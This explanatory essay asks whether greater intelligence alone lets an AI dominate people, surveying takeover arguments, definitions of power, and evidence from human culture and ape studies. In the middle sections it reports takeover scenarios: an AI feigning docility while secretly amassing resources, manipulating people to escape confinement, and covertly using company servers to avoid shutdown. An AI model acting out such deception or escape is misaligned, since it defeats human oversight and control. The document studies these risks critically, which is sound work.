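# Does intelligence by itself give the power to dominate?

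## What does it mean to say that intelligence gives power?

Many researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) fear that people will one day build machines far more intelligent than themselves and then lose control of the world to them. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces this fear to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that intelligent machines would eventually take control. The fear rests on the assumption that in conflicts of any kind, the much more intelligent side wins. Critics doubt this because they think people with power owe it mostly to force, official position, money, numbers and the willingness of others to obey.

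A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Companies already sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by acting. A plain chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent told to book a trip will search for flights, compare prices, fill in the forms and try again if the payment fails.

### The takeover argument

Versions of the argument differ, but most of them fit into five steps.

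1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than any human being.
2. Some of these systems will be agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals.
3. Some of their goals will conflict with what people want, and the systems will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.
4. Being much more intelligent, the systems will be able to take control even if people resist. (This is the disputed step.)
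5. People will then have lost their power for good.

Richard Ngo argues in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. On this view, AI systems will prevail over humans because they will come to do both better.

Even opponents have scrutinized the step from "much more intelligent" to "able to take control" less than one might expect. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) set out to refute the version of the argument in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He restated it as a list of propositions. The one at the top was that a system with enough intelligence relative to others will have a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. Benthall accepted this proposition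 provisionally because it was too large a matter for his paper, and focused on whether a machine could improve itself fast enough to get so far ahead.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the step from intelligence to power between two of its six premises. The first premise concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion. Anyone who accepts that such systems will exist has already accepted a good part of the step. The rest is in the fifth premise, that the power-seeking of these systems would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises hold by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

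Philosophers have since divided the step further. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, separate the reasons an AI system might seek power from the reasons it might obtain it, since a system could want power and fail to get it. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, observes that an AI system could have vast power without leaving people powerless. Showing that it would leave them powerless takes a further argument, which he thinks other writers have comparatively neglected.

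### Intelligence, power and domination

Raw intelligence is the ability to reason, learn, predict and plan, considered apart from the money, force, office or allies its owner has. A newcomer who works out an unfamiliar card game after one hand and starts to win is showing raw intelligence, whether or not she owns the casino. Carlsmith means something similar when he calls a system more intelligent than humans. He means that it is better at things like planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and he expressly leaves out "achieving objectives". He grants that these are separate abilities and that a mind may be strong in one and weak in another. He thinks we can still rank minds, just as we can prefer a mansion to a shack even though houses differ in many ways.

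Cognitive ability is a narrower term for what intelligence tests measure in people, usually as an IQ score on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who scores 130 has done better than about 98% of people. Because the scale ranks people against each other, it has no obvious way to express how far a machine might surpass them all.

Power has two classic definitions. Max Weber defined it as the chance that a person or group will realize their own will in a social action even against the resistance of others who take part in it, as quoted in *Studying Power* on the sociology website Who Rules America. By this definition, a father has power if he gets the family to the seaside when everyone else wanted the mountains. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), started by comparing two men who direct traffic. A man on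 a street corner "commands" the cars to keep to the right, which they would have done anyway. A policeman at a crossing orders cars to turn when most would have gone straight on, and they turn. For Dahl, only the policeman has power over the drivers, because only he changes what they do.

Dahl measured power as the difference between two probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that someone responds in a certain way if the powerful person acts, and p₂ the probability of the same response if he does not. The amount of power is M = p₁ − p₂. Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance does not change, so M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98.

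Dahl calls the professor's right to fail Jones the base of this power, the threat its means, and the holiday reading its scope. The professor is presumably just as clever when he asks as when he threatens, but only the threat moves Jones. Intelligence can help a person pick the right means, but here the base came with the professor's job. The example does not rule out intelligence as a base in other cases. Dahl's list of what a president can use to influence a senator includes charm and charisma as well as patronage and the veto, and a talent for argument could plausibly be added.

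Power is hard to compare. Dahl can get ten reluctant students to come to a Friday examination, and the New Haven police can keep about half of the drivers who park near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought it impossible to say which has more power without treating the two relationships as comparable. His reason was that there is no valid way to combine the scope of power, the number of people it reaches and how much it changes the probability of their behavior into a single scale.

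Domination is lasting control over others that they cannot effectively resist or end. An employer dominates a migrant worker if he locks up her passport and pays her too little for her ever to leave. The professor does not dominate Jones, because Jones can drop the course or wait for the summer. In Dahl's terms, domination requires a large M over a wide scope for a long time, and the people dominated must have too little power over the dominator to end it. In its full form, step four of the takeover argument is about domination of nearly everybody, so evidence that an AI system has some power over some people is not nearly enough to establish it.

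Writers on AI often use "power" in another sense, to mean the ability to change one's surroundings. An engineer who dams a river has a good deal of this power but need not command anyone who lives there. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power this way in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) classifies agents by a similar property, "efficacy", which is the ability to perceive an environment and affect it. It rates an agent's impact from 0 to 1, and considers separately whether the agent acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly on physical things. An agent confined to a simulation could control everything in it and have no power over anyone. Dahl restricted his own definition to relations among people, and for questions of takeover that restriction seems right,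 if extended only to include AI systems as parties. The ability to change one's surroundings can be a base for power over people, but it is not the same as having that power.

### The circularity problem

Whether intelligence gives power depends largely on what "intelligence" means. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's), adopts Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It then claims that if two agents with significantly different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. Under this definition, the claim is close to saying that whoever is better at getting their way will typically get it, so it is hard to imagine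 an observation that would count against it.

Defining intelligence as success in getting one's way across many domains leads to conclusions about people that hardly anybody believes. Dahl thought everyone would agree that Stalin was more powerful than Roosevelt in a great many ways. Stalin got what he wanted in agriculture, industry, war and the arts, against the resistance of millions. By this definition, he was more intelligent than Roosevelt and Einstein, and may well have been the most intelligent person who ever lived.

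A defender of Legg and Hutter can answer that their definition concerns what an agent would achieve in many environments, whereas Stalin's record comes from one career, most of it with a party and a secret police behind him. In a chemistry laboratory or on a desert island, he might do no better than an ordinary person. This fairly answers the objection based on Stalin, but it also means that the more intelligent agent won't necessarily win from the one starting point it has, against an opponent who already controls the army and the banks.

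The alternative is to define intelligence as Carlsmith does, by reasoning, learning and planning, and to leave success out of the definition. The claim that intelligence gives power is then empirical and may be false.

A sound argument cannot switch between the two meanings. Somebody might point to an AI system's mathematics to show that it is more intelligent than people, and then conclude that it would beat them in any conflict. But the mathematics is evidence about reasoning, and the conclusion follows only if "intelligent" means "successful". Bostrom's usage makes this mistake easy. Benthall complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify, and Bostrom's superintelligence outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. Its "cognitive superpowers" include strategizing, hacking and social manipulation. A system that is by definition better than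 everyone at manipulating people already has much of what it needs to gain power. No definition can establish whether a system that reasons superbly would also be superb at manipulation.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather drop the word "intelligence". They separate two steps, from growing capability to growing power and from growing power to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably increase indefinitely, but they dispute that power must follow, and they think people can intervene at the first step. In their account, those who fear superintelligence have largely given up on intervening there and put their hopes in alignment, the effort to make even very powerful systems act in human interests.

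*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, argues that the usual concept of AGI is a poor guide to which systems pose the greatest risks, because it ignores how other agents could affect what a system can do and how it behaves. The paper proposes a separate concept, "power-intelligence", and offers a simple formal model of it. Power-intelligence is an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents. The paper also classifies the relations between agents, such as competition, dependence and complementarity. It defines a dangerous AI as one that combines high power-intelligence with relations that might give it an incentive to harm others. A system that depends on people to keep its power stations running, for instance, has a reason to leave them unharmed that a pure competitor lacks.

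The new term makes the disputed step explicit without proving or refuting it. By definition, an agent with high power-intelligence can influence others. It is still unknown whether a system with very high raw intelligence would also have high power-intelligence.

### Sufficient, necessary or merely useful

The claim that intelligence gives power may mean that intelligence is sufficient for domination, so that anyone with enough of it ends up in control, whatever else they lack. A brilliant prisoner who dies in his cell is a counterexample. Or it may mean that intelligence is necessary, and nobody dominates others without it, which is false if a dull king reigns unchallenged for forty years. A weaker claim is that intelligence is one advantage among several, like height in basketball, and that the cleverer of two otherwise equal rivals wins more often. Neither example is evidence against this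 claim, because it is about averages.

The takeover argument requires intelligence to be nearly sufficient for power, but its more careful proponents defend only a qualified version of that claim. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that an AI system must combine three properties to pose a catastrophic risk: intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning opportunities to act. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) concedes that an AI agent with an unintended goal would not necessarily be a problem as long as people had enough power to prevent any harm it attempted. It adds that the agent might gain more control than people first gave it, by legitimate means, deception or force.

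The claim to test is roughly that a mind far more intelligent than ours, starting with a goal and only a few resources, such as an internet connection and some money, could gain the rest of the power it needs to dominate. Supporters point to the strategies and technologies that such a mind might devise. Critics reply that much of that remaining power consists of authority and trust, which people have to grant.

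It also matters whether intelligence is necessary for domination. If it isn't, showing that intelligence is not sufficient is less reassuring than it seems. An AI system no cleverer than a competent civil servant might still end up in control because there were millions of copies of it or because people had put it in charge of things.

The size of the gap matters too. Studies of careers and test scores compare people with one another, and differences among people may be tiny beside the difference between people and a superintelligence. Results from small gaps do not necessarily hold for large ones, and could mislead in either direction. Fifteen extra IQ points might do little for a politician, while a gap like the one between an adult and a toddler might be decisive. Or most of the benefit might come early, so that an agent that already understands most things would gain little from more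 intelligence. A large gap also does not guarantee control. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, as Carlsmith remarks, but they have never controlled what happens to mice.

Whether intelligence gives power also depends on who is on each side. An AI system that can outthink any single person cannot necessarily outthink a defence ministry. Carlsmith acknowledges that the human actors who matter most have been groups with technology, such as countries and corporations, rather than unaided individuals. He replies that AI agents can also form groups and build technology, and that human organizations are constrained by the limits of human ability in ways that an organization made up entirely of machines would not be. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than those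 people. Their comparison assumes that the AI systems helping people are on the people's side, but the takeover argument is that they might not be.

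## Why do some researchers think enough intelligence would bring power?

Researchers who expect intelligence to bring power usually start with the example of our own species, as Ngo does. Bostrom (2009) attributed humanity's dominant position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, has remarked that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.

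Hinton's remark could be true even if neither side controlled the other, as with chimpanzees and mice. To conclude from it that an AI would take over, one must also explain how a mind with few resources would acquire more.

### From thinking to control

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *The Power of Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence brings power. By "intelligence" he meant the mental abilities that any human has and a mouse lacks, rather than book learning. People kept telling him that professional success takes more than intelligence, that intelligence is no match for a gun, and that an AI would have nowhere to get money. He replied that charisma also comes from the brain, and that humans used their intelligence to invent guns and money. On this view, an AI that starts without money or weapons would be good at solving that problem.

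The argument is roughly that a mind good at solving problems in general can apply itself to engineering, planning and dealing with people. It can then make things to sell, work out what to do first, and get people to help it. This brings it money, allies and access to new places, which it can use to get more, until it has so much that nobody can stop it.

Yudkowsky's reply works better for a species than for an individual. An unarmed engineer facing an armed robber is not helped by the fact that engineers invented guns. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for laypeople based loosely on Bostrom's book, raises a similar difficulty, that lions will tear apart a lone human who has no materials to build with. It answers that an AI would start out inside human civilization, with people to persuade and computers to use.

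The FAQ gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who posted a design to an internet forum, kept some of the currency and became a multibillionaire. If a human could do that, a superintelligence with internet access could presumably do at least as well. The example shows that someone can turn an idea into a fortune without an office or an army. But Nakamoto's coins became valuable only because many people chose to buy them, and most clever people who post designs to forums don't get rich. Even several billion dollars would be far from enough to dominate a country.

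### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six strategically important tasks and called sufficient excellence at any of them a superpower. By contrast, he thought learning that an AI had an IQ of 6,455 would tell us little, because nobody knows what such a score would mean in practice.

| Superpower | What it would let an AI do |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
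| Strategizing | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruit human helpers, talk its way out of confinement, sway states and organizations |
| Hacking | Take over computers, steal money, hijack infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Create weapons, surveillance systems and the means to settle space |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

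*Superintelligence 8* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains that he counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI that negotiates better than any living diplomat would not qualify if the world's foreign ministries could negotiate better by working together.

Bostrom argues that an AI need not start with all six abilities. One that was good at programming but had poor social skills could improve itself until it had good ones. He therefore thinks the popular picture of a brilliant but awkward machine might fit an early stage of development but is little guide to the final one. An AI that was good only at strategy might maneuver human researchers into improving it.

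His takeover scenario begins with researchers who build a system that can improve itself. Once it is better at AI design than they are, its abilities improve rapidly. It then acts docile while secretly gathering money, computers and human helpers, and strikes when it no longer needs to hide.

Bostrom retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's to show how little physical ability an AI would need. The AI works out how to design proteins for particular jobs, orders DNA from commercial laboratories by email, and gets someone to mix the vials that arrive, either by paying or by tricking them. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. The science would take superhuman ability, but Bostrom notes that finding a gullible person on the internet takes only human skill.

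Bostrom also assumes a great deal about the science. No experiment in his scenario fails, whereas engineers ordinarily build prototypes and watch them break. He says we should not fixate on the details, since a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any we can think of, and would not adopt one that we can already see would fail. This is a fair answer to critics who find flaws in one particular plan, but it doesn't show that a good plan exists. Even a grandmaster who avoids foolish moves will lose with a bare king against a king and queen.

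*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, lists as a separate premise that a superintelligent system would have the means to bring all resources on earth, including humans, under its control. Bostrom's arguments about what an AI would want don't support this premise. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, complains that Bostrom simply assumes that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing humanity to a human facing a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if it is more like an elephant facing a mouse.

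### Getting far enough ahead

Even a system with superpowers might face rivals that have them too. Bostrom argues that whether anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far the leader gets ahead, which depends on how fast AI improves.

Bostrom models the speed of improvement as dI/dt = O/R. I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimization power" (skilled effort) that goes into improving it, and R is its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. As the system gets better, it supplies more of O itself. In one example, its capability doubles every 18 months while outsiders do nearly all the work. Once its own contribution equals theirs, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months its capability has grown a thousandfold. This acceleration requires R to keep falling as I rises. If R stays constant and the system does all the work, growth is only exponential,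 like compound interest. Bostrom offers both cases as illustrations and concedes that nobody knows how R would behave.

Bostrom then looks at past technology races. For six technologies, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several warheads, the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union ranged from about one month to 60 months. Suppose an AI project has a six-month lead. It needs nine months to reach the point where the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. It finishes in month 12, and its rival, on the same schedule, reaches the first point only in month 15. Bostrom thinks this lead would be enough to disable the rival for good.

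Others doubt that a lead in AI would so easily become a lead in everything. In a comment on Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to someone discussing a team with a billion-dollar budget. He pointed out that if such a team became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He thought somebody was much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start taking the world's. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could be decisive, especially if it came as a surprise. He said that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

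Bostrom also asks whether the leader would use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not conquer the world. He gives several reasons why people hold back, including the cost, the risk and distrust within the group. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power from the rest, then 35 of the 60 can later do the same to the other 25, so each of the 60 has a reason not to join the first seizure. A single unified AI would not have this problem, though a million copies of an AI might if they did not trust each other.

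Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a slightly different claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, their first premise is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. They illustrate this with a story in which an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, and people turn to the AI for cures. They don't predict that this will happen, but they think the smartest entity around would have many ways to do things that no human had thought possible.

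The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that dominating people may be much harder than destroying them, since it might require a position that no existing or future attack could threaten.

### Why geniuses might be poor evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares support their premise by noting how easily a modern military would defeat an army from the 1800s. The Argument's reviewer, who accepts the premise but not the whole book, prefers to compare parents with small children. A five-year-old who locks a parent in a room to get ice cream will fail, because the child does not know what it takes to lock an adult in. The comparison is useful because the adult starts out locked in, but it mixes two advantages, since the parent has decades of experience as well as a better ability to plan.

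A critic might object that geniuses do not rule the world, so greater intelligence does not by itself bring power. The usual reply is that geniuses are hardly smarter than the rest of us. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence would be smarter than us in the way that an average person is smarter than a beetle or a worm, and he cites Yudkowsky for the view that differences among humans are trivial compared with that gap.

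*Superintelligence FAQ* compares two invented scales of intelligence. On the everyday scale, a chimpanzee scores 30, a "village idiot" 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On the other, based on evolution and neuroscience, the chimpanzee scores 60, the village idiot 90, the average person 98 and Einstein 100. The second scale puts humans close together because evolution took about fifty million years to get from rat-like animals to chimpanzees, about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, and no further evolution to produce Einstein, only ordinary variation. If this is right, a brilliant physicist's career shows what a two-point advantage over the average person can do, but is little evidence of what an advantage of hundreds of points could do.

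The reply weakens the evidence from human careers but gives no evidence that a very large gap in intelligence would bring control. For that evidence, its supporters have to look outside our species or rely on imagination. The reply also measures minds by how much evolution had to change them, which may be a poor guide to what they can do.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) ("x-risk" means existential risk), Katja Grace answers that performance often varies a lot among humans. Her example is chess, where a lead of 400 points in Elo rating means odds of about ten to one. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 points, which by the Elo formula is odds of 100,000 to one, and the gap between amateur play and random moves at perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. The history of chess computers also suggests that the human range is wide. They took about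 four decades to cross it, reaching amateur level in the 1950s and the level of the world champion only in 1997.

Her figures are rough, and the second comes from guesses on a question-and-answer site. The human range is five times as wide as the space beneath it if 400 is right, and somewhat narrower than that space if 2,800 is right. Even then, the range isn't trivial. Both sides may be right, since human brains may be nearly identical while what people can do with them differs enormously. If so, we can learn something from careers, at least about skills that vary as much as chess does, but we can't learn from chess whether the skills that win power vary that much.

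Some people think a small advantage in intelligence would be enough to dominate. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a forum post, argues that an AI only has to be slightly and consistently better than its opponents at making decisions. It uses the example of a team video game in which every 1,500 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning by three. A player 12,000 points above the average therefore has odds of 3⁸, or 6,561 to one. But the argument is circular, because the post defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. The example also works only if everybody keeps playing. Card counters have a small, consistent edge over casinos, and casinos usually make them leave.

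### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky thinks AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AI systems that can do roughly what a skilled person can do working remotely from a computer. He supposes for the sake of argument that they coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves aside why they would want to.

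Karnofsky argues that because training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same machines to run many copies of it. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assuming that such a system arrives around 2036, he estimated that the machines could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one, so their number might reach billions.

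Karnofsky argues that because people could switch the computers off, AI systems would look for property where nobody could shut them down. They might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or secretly use a company's servers while making them appear to be doing the company's work. In the meantime they would mostly behave well, as a discontented population does before a revolution. He was still defending the view in a 2023 interview, published by Wiblin and Harris, on how AIs might take over "even if they're no smarter than humans".

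Faster thinking would have much the same effect as more copies. *Superintelligence FAQ* imagines an AI with Einstein's ability that thinks 200 times faster. If Einstein had one revolutionary idea every five years, the AI would have one about every nine days. The speedup applies only to problems that can be solved by thinking alone, because a month-long experiment would still take a month.

The hard part of Karnofsky's argument is coordination among AI systems. Critics object that many companies and governments would have AI systems and would keep each other in check. He answers that the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. That is true only if the AIs side with each other, including the ones people rely on for defence. Otherwise, several hundred million capable AIs would be a workforce and not a combined force against humans. But the argument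 doesn't require superior intelligence to bring any power, because it rests on numbers and resources.

### What would have to be true

The argument from superior minds holds only if skill at solving problems carries over to the skills that win power, including skill with people. The system would also have to outdo organized humanity, not just its cleverest member. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, worked on it.

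Intelligence would also need enough headroom, meaning room to improve on the best human performance. Tic-tac-toe has none, because a careful child already plays it perfectly. Weather forecasting may have little, because the weather is chaotic. Grace guesses that there is plenty of headroom in the areas that matter but calls it an open question. If politics were as chaotic as the weather, a superintelligence could plan a coup only slightly better than a good general could.

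The argument from numbers doesn't depend on most of this, but it assumes that the systems would act together. Both arguments also assume that people would leave the systems some way to start gaining power. Grace points out that a person's power depends a great deal on whether others employ, pay and listen to them, and people may refuse to treat AI systems that way.

Finally, the advantage of being more intelligent would have to grow faster than the advantage of already being in charge. Grace knows of no reason to expect this in general, since people with money and allies can also use them to get more. Suppose an AI starts with a millionth of its opponents' resources and doubles that fraction every month. It would catch up after about 20 months. But after ten months it would have only about a thousandth of their resources, and if they noticed it then and could close its accounts, it would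 never catch up.

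## Do humans dominate other animals because they are smarter?

Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do. People cut down the forests gorillas live in and set up the reserves that protect them. According to Campanella (2024), the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the human lineage around ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "gorilla problem" for the worry that humans could end up in the gorillas' position. He asks, according to The Next Web, whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines that are substantially more intelligent than they are.

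The analogy claims that humans control what happens to gorillas because humans are smarter, and that a machine could be as much smarter than us as we are than gorillas. Grace doubts the first claim because elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, which is much the same point Carlsmith made with chimpanzees and mice. If intelligence doesn't usually give one species control over another, humans are an exception, and the analogy depends on what made them one. Besides large brains, humans have language, skilled hands and a habit of cooperating with strangers.

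### Knowledge that builds up over generations

The main rival explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that grow over generations because people learn from one another. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that humans may be smarter than other animals, but that nobody is nearly smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. They are answering psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who credit humanity's spread across the world to "improvisational intelligence", an ability to reason about cause and effect that lets people invent tools and traps suited to wherever they live.

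Boyd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being marooned on an Arctic beach in November. A newcomer would have to reinvent the methods the region's Inuit used to survive there before freezing or starving. The Inuit made parkas from caribou skins, which they took in autumn because the fur was then the right thickness. They sewed their boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. With no trees to burn, they carved lamps from soapstone and fueled them with seal fat. To catch a seal, a hunter laid a bit of down over its breathing hole and waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

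Sir John Franklin set out from Britain in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage, with two ships, a large library and enough food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and every man died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on that island for almost a thousand years, and the name of its main harbor means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and went on to complete the passage.

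The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had to feed the crews of two large ships in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups, whereas Amundsen had only a handful of men. Even so, Franklin's men had about two years to use their intelligence, and they did not work out what any Netsilik adult knew.

Culture can also produce good designs that nobody planned. In 1824 a Greenlandic hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he put down the paddle to aim. He fastened a wooden plate to the stern to imitate a ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters copied him with even cruder plates, which they hid under the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates steadied the kayak, and over the next fifty years other hunters gradually improved them into the modern kayak keel.

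### Losing skills without losing intelligence

If people's abilities depend so much on learning from others, a group should be able to lose them without becoming less intelligent. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia at the end of the last ice age. Over about 8,000 years, Tasmanians lost valuable skills and technologies, probably including bone tools and cold-weather clothing. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) puts the island's 18th-century population at about 4,000.

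In Henrich's model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person around. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or insight, and a larger population produces more of these lucky copies. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much the copies vary, N is the number of learners, and ε is a constant of about 0.577. Skill rises if N is above a threshold of e^(α/β − ε) and falls if N is below it. Suppose that for some simple skill α is seven times β. The threshold is then about 620 people. If α is nine times β for a harder skill, the threshold is about 4,550. A population of 4,000 would keep the simple skill and gradually lose the harder one. (The two ratios are only illustrations, since nobody has measured them for Tasmania.)

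Critics have argued that population size explains neither the Tasmanian losses nor the other changes in cultural complexity that archaeologists have attributed to it. The model also assumes that the lost skills were still worth having, but Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better example, because they clearly needed the tools they lost. According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the group, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows, but did not know how to make them. For about forty years they could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish in their streams. Around 1862 some Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make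 the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow. The epidemic itself may have caused some of the earlier decline, but for two generations people with ordinary human brains failed to work out how to make a bow.

### The Stone Age genius

Grace compares two imaginary people, a Stone Age genius called Alice and an ordinary present-day American called Bob. Alice might spend a whole day fetching water, while Bob can have drinks, furniture and electronics delivered from across the world. Much of Bob's power probably comes from intelligence, but mostly the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between her time and his. He also benefits from banks, instant messaging and other ways of coordinating with millions of people.

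Grace concludes that human-level intelligence on its own gets you "nearly nothing", and that we should not expect an AI only as smart as a human to do much better by itself than Alice. She adds that within a single society, being smarter doesn't give anyone better technology than their neighbors have. Someone twice as clever as everybody else might earn more and so buy more of what society produces, but the phones available to them would be the same.

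The writer David Chapman makes a similar point about the whole species. He says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, that they began to accumulate technologies that gave them significant power only a few thousand years ago, and that the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from better brains. He seems to date the change too late. Boyd and colleagues put people at the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago and near the southern tip of South America by 13,000 years ago, while chimpanzees have never lived outside Africa. But human power has grown enormously since then, and Chapman is surely right that brains did not grow with it.

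These comparisons show that culture explains most of the difference between Alice and Bob. But because everyone in them has a human brain, they can't show that culture explains the difference between Alice and a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee raised in 21st-century America does not end up like Bob. Amundsen learned to live like the Netsilik in two winters, and no chimpanzee could have done that in a lifetime. Culture may give humans their power, but some feature of the human mind must make culture possible.

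### Apes and toddlers

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tried to identify that feature. Small children should beat apes at all kinds of mental tasks if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly at social tasks if humans are specially equipped to learn from each other.

The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans from a care center in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose that age because the children could talk but were years away from school. All the apes and children did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward after the experimenter moved it. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching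 someone else solve it. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding what others see and want | 65% | 40% | 36% |

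The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and about twice as well on the social ones. In one physical task, reaching a reward with a stick, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded but only 23% of the children did. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the idea that humans differ from apes only in general intelligence.

About two thirds of the 38-point gap between children and chimpanzees on the social tasks comes from learning by watching. The researchers measured this with a single task, which is the most relevant one to cumulative culture but had only three trials. Boyd and colleagues describe other experiments that suggest one reason why children do so well at it. When an adult adds pointless steps while opening a puzzle box, children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones. Copying everything looks less clever,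 but it lets children pick up techniques that nobody around them fully understands.

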